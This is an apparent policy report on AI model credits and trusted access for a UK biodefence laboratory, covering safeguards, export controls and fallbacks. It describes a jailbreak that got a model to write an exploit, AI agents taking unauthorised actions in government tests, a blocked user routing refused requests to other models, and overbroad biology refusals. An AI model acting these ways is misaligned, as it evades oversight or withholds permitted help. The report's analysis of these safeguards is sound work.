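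Because Anthropic committed to provide "up to" a maximum, falling prices could also reduce the value of the credits it provides. Suppose the Lab needs analysis that costs £60 million at today's prices. If prices halve before the Lab starts, Anthropic will have to provide only £30 million of credits. The Lab would still get all the analysis it needs, but the value of the credits it received would be even further below the headline figure.

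AI companies regularly retire old models, which can waste work that the Lab has already paid for. The Lab can spend its remaining credits on the replacement, but if it had spent six months checking how often one model raised false alarms about outbreaks, it would have to repeat at least some of those tests on the new one. The Lab may also need to change its software. TrustList noted that GPT-6.2 changed how one of OpenAI's interfaces preserves a model's reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation, and that OpenAI published a guide to help customers adapt. Credits would pay for the tokens used in new tests, but the Lab would have to use its public money for staff time.

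### What earlier credit schemes suggest

Anthropic already gives credits to scientists through its AI for Science programme. In August 2026, it offered researchers in any field up to $50,000 in credits per project, having previously supported mostly biologists. The full £100 million would pay for 2,680 grants of $50,000. To use the credits in four years, the Lab would need the equivalent of 670 such projects a year, or between four and five for each of its 150 employees.

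At the same time, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists at universities and non-profits a year of free or discounted Claude subscriptions, and told laboratories to apply for credits if they needed more. This suggests that Anthropic expected a subscription to be enough for many research groups, and that even $50,000 was meant for unusually heavy users. The Lab will presumably use agents more than a typical university group does, but the difference in scale is still large.

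The results of AI for Science are hard to judge. Anthropic mentioned progress on the Riemann zeta function and Claude's work on protein design as the kind of ambitious research it wanted to support, but did not attribute either to a particular grant. It also gave no totals for credits issued or used. The share of biologists who used their full allowance would have been an especially good guide to how quickly the Lab might use its own.

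Access was a clearer problem. Researchers in biology and chemistry could spend their credits only on Anthropic's Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its stronger Mythos models, but had enrolled only the first participants. A biologist could therefore have $50,000 of credits and still be unable to use the company's best model, so the Lab's credits are worth much more if they come with trusted access.

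OpenAI made $1 million in credits available to each recipient of its biosecurity grants, twenty times Anthropic's limit for a scientific project. OpenAI's £100 million in credits for the Lab is equivalent to 134 of those awards.

Anthropic has also provided credits through Project Glasswing, in which outside organisations use its models to look for security flaws in software. It is much easier to spend credits quickly on software, because an agent can find a flaw, write a fix and test it entirely on a computer, then move on to the next flaw. A candidate vaccine may spend months in the laboratory between rounds of design, and the Lab would use few credits on it during that time.

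## What does trusted access allow, and who sets its limits?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who qualifies for trusted access to their models, what approved users may do and when to withdraw permission. The US government helped Anthropic develop its biology programme, and OpenAI uses an American definition to determine which research it forbids. The UK government has not announced that it will have any say in either scheme.

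### Why credits are not enough

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology in requests and answers, to decide which biology queries Fable passes to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the original Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic retrained the classifier over the summer, and biology queries then fell back to Opus about 85% less often in its tests.

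The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable continued to hand over some harmless questions close to the boundary, as well as requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, the subjects a biosecurity laboratory works on.

A more precise classifier would not fully solve this. Anthropic gave the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The text of a request rarely proves who sent it or what kind of laboratory they work in, so the company has to check that separately.

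OpenAI has a similar problem. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI now has one approval process for biology work on its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, so the Lab might need two permissions from OpenAI alone.

The credits would still be useful for a lot of work without trusted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference on that test. Cleaning data, writing software and modelling the spread of cases would probably trigger few blocks, but designing vaccines and drugs would trigger many more.

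### The evidence behind the restrictions

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials that measured how much a model could help an attacker. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with access to Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

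Those models are now several generations old, but the result was a change from 2023, when an experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between people who used AI and people who used only the internet.

Turning a good plan into a weapon is still difficult. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures in a real laboratory, and it found no sign that Claude helped. But the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which gives little support to the hope that a lack of practical skill would stop most novices. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the matter.

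The trials studied amateurs, so they don't by themselves justify blocking professional virologists. Anthropic relies on later assessments to justify that. In August 2026 it reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the next version as more capable, but still below the next risk tier in the company's safety policy.

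Anthropic carried out these assessments and decided what restrictions should follow from them. The assessments are a good reason not to offer every biological capability to any paying customer, but a much weaker reason to refuse a public laboratory that has passed a security check, which is why both companies make exceptions.

### OpenAI's route

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) sets three conditions for access. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have the governance to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

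OpenAI began with large American customers, including Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Axios also noted that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train such models. Vetting one model's users would not meet that demand, because another developer could train a model on the same data and release it to everyone.

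OpenAI later opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. It offers those without a business account a workspace that it manages, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which could suit a laboratory that has not yet built its own systems. In September the company ended the research preview and promised eligible organisations each new Rosalind model on release. It still reviews every organisation that wants API access, according to the *Rosalind* product page.

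Rosalind Biodefense, the programme through which the Lab will get its access, followed in May 2026. OpenAI announced sponsored access for developers of defensive tools, and separately extended GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied bodies with public health or biodefence missions. The first partners were:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA
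- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that designs and evaluates medical countermeasures
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which planned to add the model to its protein-engineering software
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and wants to develop them much faster.

The Lab is a non-profit outside government, so it resembles the developers covered by one part of the programme. But it will work closely with UKHSA and Dstl, which would presumably apply under the other part as allied government bodies. A joint project could need approval under both parts before everyone involved could use the model.

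OpenAI's application form has questions on who will do the work, what they plan to do, when and where they will do it, and how they will share the results. It then has two questions on responsible use and biosecurity, one on security and access controls, and two on the readiness of the team and organisation. Each answer can be up to 2,500 characters, or about 400 words. OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive. It doesn't give rejected applicants detailed feedback, but they can revise their proposal and reapply.

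The government's announcement makes an outright rejection of the Lab very unlikely. The security questions could still delay it, because the Lab hasn't chosen a site and so cannot describe who controls access to it.

### What OpenAI allows and forbids

OpenAI published its wider policy in June 2026 as *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan covering trusted access, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and the measurement of risks and benefits. Under the plan, trusted institutions can use GPT-Rosalind "and future life-sciences models". This probably explains why the Cabinet Office promised the Lab "models" when the original programme offered only one.

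For government partners, the plan limits access to authorised users and clearly defined projects, and requires strong data protection and expert review of the scientific results. The review should help the Lab as well as OpenAI, because a model can write a persuasive case for a poor vaccine candidate, and a specialist may spot the flaw before anyone spends money making it.

OpenAI also monitors how trusted institutions use its models and can "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". That wording covers a laboratory that breaks the rules, but it would also cover one that has done nothing wrong if OpenAI decided that a new model was riskier than expected.

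The clearest prohibition is on gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Approved users may not use the models to design, plan, optimise, conduct or troubleshoot "dangerous" research of this kind. OpenAI takes its definition from US Executive Order 14292, or any US framework that replaces it. A future US administration could therefore change what the Lab may ask a model without any decision by OpenAI or the British government.

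Most vaccine and biosurveillance work falls well outside this ban. The difficult cases will be studies of how a natural virus might become more dangerous to people. Public health teams want to know which changes to watch for, but the same knowledge could help someone make those changes deliberately. The Lab would be wise to agree with OpenAI in advance how to handle such projects.

An action plan states policy, but a customer must also sign a contract. The closest published example of such a contract is OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the use of the company's general models for biology. The customer must have misconduct policies, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person in charge of them. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole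 discretion".

The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim because someone misused the customer's access. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a term. The Lab may not qualify for this exemption, because the government plans to make it independent. The contract for GPT-Rosalind may be different, and a £100 million partner can probably negotiate better terms than those on a web form. But under the standard terms, OpenAI could stop the Lab's biology work on these models overnight, and the credits would be of little use for that work until OpenAI restored access.

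### Anthropic's route

Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic first released the two together in June 2026, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and has kept the arrangement since.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same per token, so the Lab's credits would buy the same number of tokens on either, but Astra and OpenAI's newest Rosalind model differ from each other in price.

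Life scientists apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams apply through a separate scheme. Approval in biology relaxes the safeguards on professional research and development but leaves all the others in place, so a vaccine designer, for example, would not gain permission to use Mythos for hacking.

The programme also covers Anthropic's cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, which may matter almost as much as access to Mythos. In a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. For some of the Lab's work, trusted access could matter more than the choice of model.

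It is less clear how quickly a British laboratory could join. Anthropic now invites life sciences researchers to apply and does not specify a country. But when it launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit international partners. The Cabinet Office's promise of trusted access suggests that Anthropic expected to be able to admit the Lab, but the promise included no date.

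Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can check them for misuse. This could be a problem for a laboratory that handles patient records or sensitive defence work. The company is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in the customer's infrastructure and runs the automated checks there. By default, the customer's staff would carry out any human review. Until that system is ready, only some cybersecurity customers are exempt from the 30-day retention for Mythos 5.2, so the Lab might have to remove sensitive details from its requests or wait.

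Anthropic runs a biosecurity assessment on applications to AI for Science, even for small grants of credits. Passing it doesn't give applicants access to Mythos.

### What is known about Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a similar programme for biological research with Gemini. The best guide is how it released AlphaFold 3. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that anyone can use a version of the model through an API, while academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

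The Lab would probably qualify as non-commercial. Downloaded weights would give it more secure access than the other offers, because it could run the model on its own machines and DeepMind would have no simple way to cut it off. DeepMind is much less likely to offer weights for Gemini, which is a commercial product, so the Lab should expect access that the company can withdraw.

### How the schemes compare with an independent standard

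Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after interviews with model developers, funders and biosecurity experts and a workshop in September 2025. NTI has received one of OpenAI's biosecurity grants, but the non-profit Sentinel Bio paid for this work.

The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. The requirements are lower for use through an API, because the developer can then monitor requests and keep its safeguards in place.

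| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A developer might identify a user by checking an institutional email address. It might also establish that the user has a reason for access by holding a video call, inspecting an identity document and looking for publications. For a specific project, it would check the funding or contact a second person at the institution.

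Carter and Butchello designed the framework for tools trained on biological data. Basecamp Research's models fit that description better than Claude or Gemini, although the government announced no access conditions for Basecamp's models. Applying the framework to general models goes beyond its intended use, but the comparison is useful. If GPT-Rosalind and Mythos count as high-risk tools, then under the framework API users should have to prove who they are and why they need access.

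Applicants to OpenAI's biodefence programme need a specific project, a security plan and a plan for sharing results, even though they never receive the full model. Anthropic also vets users and monitors what they do, but it has published less detail about its checks in its announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

Both companies do worse on openness. Carter and Butchello want "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria", and warn that checks of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions. OpenAI publishes its broad principles, but a rejected applicant cannot find out which one it failed. The Lab is new and has no publications, so it might do badly in an ordinary review, but its government backing should make up for this. A small research group abroad that wanted to work with the Lab might have neither a track record nor government backing.

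### Judging a scientist's intent

Account closures in 2026 showed how hard these decisions are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. None involved Fable or Mythos.

In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more harmful virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. The company became more suspicious because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

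By contrast, Opus 5 drafted the whole of another application, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though Anthropic pointed out that the same findings could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers, who studied venoms and toxins largely for medical purposes, also met little resistance. The fifth researcher, who worked on bird flu, used only older and weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help.

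Anthropic described the researchers as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm, but it closed their accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, it said it did so because they had used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, which is much easier for a company to establish than a user's purpose.

Experts and reporters drew stronger conclusions from the same evidence. Volz's article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

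Anthropic had also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, called the activity potentially concerning, but Anthropic wrote that most of it was ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions, which was fair to scientists who may be innocent, but it means outsiders cannot check the evidence or settle these disagreements.

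Some of the warning signs could also appear in the Lab's legitimate work. Dstl is a military research institute. One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to describe the materials vaguely in official reports, and a British defence scientist might do the same to protect secrets. If Anthropic knew only what such a user typed, it could easily make the wrong decision.

Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow all beneficial work while stopping all harmful work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The cases support this fairly well, since the company can learn more from checking an institution in advance than from reading its prompts. But checking individuals has limits too. Anthropic recalled that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research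 was basic or defensive and could honestly have said so if asked about their intentions.

The closures also showed that strict limits on Claude do much less good if a capable rival has none, a weakness that no single company can fix. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request was back within days, and sent the requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other developers.

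### Should companies vet public scientists?

Critics of the restrictions worry most about lost research. The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that technology is inherently dual-use, and that AI in the laboratory could greatly speed up the search for new treatments. It imagines a rule holding every new model to Fable 5's original safeguards, which blocked questions about people's own health and their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic has since relaxed those blocks, but the objection still applies to professional biology, where nobody counts the treatments delayed because a researcher had to use a weaker model.

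Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company's biology work has moved beyond computer experiments. Anthropic now runs its own laboratory while deciding which other laboratories can use its best model for biology. There is no evidence that it has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but it would be hard for a refused applicant to tell, or for Anthropic to prove, whether the reason was safety or business.

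Public scientists also object that a researcher who had passed every official check could still fail a company's review, with no public body to hear an appeal. In Britain, laboratories must already tell the Home Office if they hold certain pathogens, and the Home Secretary can bar a named person from access to them. Ministers answer to Parliament for those decisions, and courts can review them.

The safety argument for letting companies set the limits is that somebody has to decide now, and no government yet licenses advanced biological AI. The company sees misuse first and can stop it within minutes. Wrongly approving a scientist could also contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than the time a scientist loses when wrongly refused. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and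 Prevention, told Volz that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. Even a temporary restriction helps if defenders use the time to prepare.

This is a strong argument for restricting access, but a weaker one for leaving every decision to the companies. The UK government knows far more than OpenAI or Anthropic about whether a British laboratory is genuine and its staff trustworthy, while the companies know more about what their models can do and how people misuse them. The UK could certify the Lab and its staff, and the companies could keep the power to suspend an account in an emergency, provided they gave reasons and allowed a quick appeal. Anthropic has already developed its biology programme with the US government, so it evidently accepts some official involvement.

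A fast appeal would matter most during an outbreak, when cases could multiply in even a short suspension. The Lab could protect itself by testing its most important software on both companies' models in advance, so it could switch if one withdrew access.

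## Could the lab lose access to American models?

The Lab could lose access to American models at a few hours' notice. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models. By September it had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. It lifted the June order after 18 days and dropped the request within weeks of the first press reports. The Lab is therefore more likely to face short interruptions, or long waits for the newest models, than a permanent ban.

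### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

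Export controls let the US government require a licence before an American company supplies certain technology to foreigners. Under this order, a British scientist would have lost access even while visiting a laboratory in California.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, LBC reported, so British customers could not get round the order through Amazon. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

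The order concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Lab could therefore lose a model it uses to design vaccines because of a fairly minor cybersecurity flaw.

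On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about 19 days. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the US government:

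- expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and advance copies of its threat reports
- dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research and testing
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Foreign organisations did not all get Mythos 5 back at once. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September, after months of talks.

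### Why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's summary of that report, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

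Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. ITPro asked for comment for its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* but received none before publication. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company, telling ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported the White House's request to the two companies. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed it. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Stan also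 quoted Anthropic's launch announcement, which limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and promised to work with the government to admit others "as quickly as possible".

The request may not be the only reason Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet AISI could still test it. In those tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. These incidents may have contributed to its decision on Mythos 5.1, although Ticong found no direct evidence of a link.

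The US government reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report that the companies could again share new models with AISI before release. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed this on 12 October. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither article mentioned a written agreement or reported that AISI had now received Mythos 5.1.

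The Lab would not have needed Mythos 5.1 before release, because its job is to use models, not to test them for the government. But it would have been affected by the limits on who could use the model at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the users of Mythos 5.1 as vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. At launch, these could have included an American vaccine laboratory but not a British one.

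### Can British organisations use these models now?

Any British organisation can buy access to Claude Fable 5.2, either directly from Anthropic or through the large American cloud services. But the model's safeguards block much of the biology work the Lab would want to do.

Access to Mythos 5.2 is less certain. The rules allow British laboratories to apply, but Anthropic may not have admitted any, and it may need the US government's agreement to do so. The Cabinet Office promised the Lab "trusted model access" from Anthropic without naming Mythos, so Anthropic could arguably keep that promise by relaxing the safeguards on a cheaper Opus model.

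OpenAI's route looks clearer. The Lab probably does not need to qualify as an allied government body, because Rosalind Biodefense also sponsors developers outside government. Allied status might not help much in a crisis anyway, since the June order applied to "any foreign national", with no exception for citizens of friendly countries.

### Four ways access could end

Credits are a claim on a company, and the company can honour them only while it is able and willing to serve the Lab.

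| Cause | What happened in 2026 | Would credits protect the Lab? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law or a government request | The June order; the September request | No | A US licence or exemption agreed in advance |
| Company policy | Anthropic and OpenAI set and revised their own access rules | Only if the agreement limits the company's discretion | Notice, reasons and a quick appeal |
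| Model retirement | Both companies replaced their top models within months | Mostly | Time to test the replacement before the old model goes |
| A dispute between a company and a government | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | No | A second supplier already in use |

American law is the most serious threat to the Lab's access, because no contract with the Lab could oblige Anthropic to break it. The UK government could ask for a standing exemption for the Lab, but the Cabinet Office announced none. Informal requests can have much the same effect as law. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies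 could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

An interruption like June's would waste few credits. If the Lab spent £25 million of Anthropic's credits a year, 19 days without access would leave about £1.3 million unspent, which it could use later if the credits had not expired. A fair agreement would extend the expiry date by the length of any interruption. The lost time could be much more serious. If cases in an outbreak doubled every four days, they would grow about 27-fold in 19 days.

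Another cutoff could also last longer. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost the models along with everyone else, which must have put pressure on Washington to settle the matter. If Anthropic learns to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer American voters and companies would complain.

A company can also cut off the Lab under its own rules, without a government request. The vetting terms described earlier give OpenAI and Anthropic wide discretion, however many credits the Lab has. The Lab would have to negotiate limits on that discretion separately.

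Credits offer better protection when a company retires a model, since the Lab can normally spend the rest of its balance on the replacement. But the replacement might be available only to Americans at first, as Mythos 5.1 was. If Anthropic then retired the older version on its usual schedule, the Lab could be left with no Mythos model, even though nobody had decided to exclude it. It would be sensible to ask both companies to keep an old model available to the Lab until it can use the replacement.

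Disputes between companies and governments are harder to predict. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Two months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described this as a blacklisting and reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it. Such a label would not stop a British laboratory from using Claude, but it could make joint projects with American defence scientists awkward if they were not allowed to run software that the Lab had built on Claude.

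Britain could have a dispute of its own with one of the companies or with Washington, perhaps over something unrelated to biology. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. Nothing in the public record shows that speech laws influenced Anthropic. But ministers may find it harder to regulate AI companies strictly if a public laboratory depends on those companies' goodwill.

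### Relying on technology built overseas

The government package that included £200 million in American pledges also included Narayan's warning that Britain should not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The pledges are consistent with the warning if "entirely" is taken literally, because the Lab will also have British public money and a British partner.

The pledges are likely to increase the Lab's dependence on American models. For four years, the Lab would have up to £50 million a year in credits and £25 million a year in public money. A scientist choosing a model for a new project could use Claude or GPT-Rosalind for free, while most alternatives would use money budgeted for salaries and experiments. After a few years, much of the Lab's software would probably be designed around American models.

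Three British bodies raised this problem in October 2026. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument of George Williamson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, that Britain needs its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, asked for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could end up as merely a valuable customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Ahead of the Budget, the trade body UKAI made a similar complaint, that the government's approach was too fragmented (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). UKAI's members would presumably gain from more spending on British AI, but the other two bodies have less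 of a commercial stake.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects American restrictions to grow. He argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is some evidence against his prediction, since British lobbying evidently worked. Biodefence should also be one of the easier cases for Britain to make for access, because an outbreak the Lab helps stop in Britain is less likely to reach the United States.

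Ministers were still right to accept the credits. No British-owned company makes a general model as capable as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, so refusing them would have left the Lab with weaker tools all the time, rather than just for the few weeks it might lose access. But the Lab also needs a backup for when the American models are unavailable.

### What could the Lab use instead?

The easiest fallback is to switch to another large AI company. The Lab will have separate balances with OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably some access to Gemini. Switching would have worked reasonably well in June, when the order named only Anthropic's two newest models, and would have helped in early September, when AISI received GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

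Having several suppliers gives the lab much less protection against a broad American policy. The September request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, so a British customer might have had to wait for the newest model from either company. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) listed Google with OpenAI and Anthropic among the main developers of closed models, which the US government planned to review for security.

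An older model from the same company may be the most useful alternative in a short interruption. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout the June ban. On the protein-design test described earlier, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored only 2.5 percentage points below Mythos 5.2 when Anthropic switched off its safeguards. If the Lab had approval to use Opus with relaxed safeguards, losing Mythos might slow its work only slightly.

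An American order against Claude would not directly affect Basecamp's models, so the Lab could use them to continue its work on proteins and genetic sequences, but they are unlikely to replace a general model. They would be a safer fallback if the Lab could run them on its own machines, because using an American cloud service would leave the Lab partly dependent on the United States.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer the strongest protection against a cut-off because no company can remotely switch off a copy on the Lab's own computers. The planned US reviews apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie, so new open models may reach Britain with less delay.

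The main doubt about open models is whether they are good enough. Anthropic's investigation in June found a little evidence that they are, since the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit that had led to the ban on Fable 5. But that was a single cybersecurity task, and an easy one by Anthropic's account. The Lab would have to compare open models with Claude and GPT-Rosalind on its own biological problems, and decide whether to use a Chinese model on work it shares with Dstl. Running the model on computers with no internet connection would greatly reduce the risk of leaks, but the Lab would still have to check the model's answers for hidden flaws.

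Most of these plans require domestic computing, since a downloaded model is useless without chips to run it. The UK government is offering up to £60 million over six years for two new AI laboratories, plus access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The cash amounts to up to about £10 million a year across both laboratories, a fifth of what the Lab could receive annually in American credits. The money is for basic AI research, and the government has not promised the Lab a share of the computing power. Most of the chips would probably be American designs too, but chips already in a British building are much harder to withdraw than an online service.

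The Lab could use American models for vaccine design and other research that can wait a few weeks, and keep a simpler system on British computers for biosurveillance, which has to run every day. It wouldn't need to build a British rival to Claude. Staff would need to switch to the British system regularly, because a fallback that nobody has used for a year may fail in an emergency. Anthropic's credits could not pay for those computers, and OpenAI's promised compute could help only if it can run other developers' models. Even then, it would be no use as a fallback if the US government had ordered OpenAI to cut off foreign customers.

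## Can AI models improve biodefence, and what can credits not pay for?

AI models can already speed up some of the reading, analysis and design that biodefence depends on, but there is no good public evidence yet that they have shortened a real outbreak. Laboratory tests, trials and manufacturing take up most of the time between the appearance of a new disease and a usable vaccine, and model credits cannot pay for them. The credits will therefore probably help the Lab more with detection, its first task, than with countermeasures, its second, unless someone provides more cash for experiments.

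### How sequencing can reveal an outbreak

An ordinary laboratory test checks for one known microbe or a short list of them. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a microbe that nobody thought to look for. The sequencing machine produces millions of short fragments of genetic code from a swab or a bottle of sewage. Software then removes the human fragments and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. Some fragments may match a dangerous pathogen, but many match nothing, usually because they come from a harmless microbe that nobody has catalogued.

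Anomaly detection helps analysts decide which results matter. A program estimates how many cases of an illness, or how much of a genetic sequence, to expect in a given place and season, and raises an alert when the actual figure is far higher. It can also flag an unknown sequence whose share of the samples keeps doubling, as would happen if a virus were spreading.

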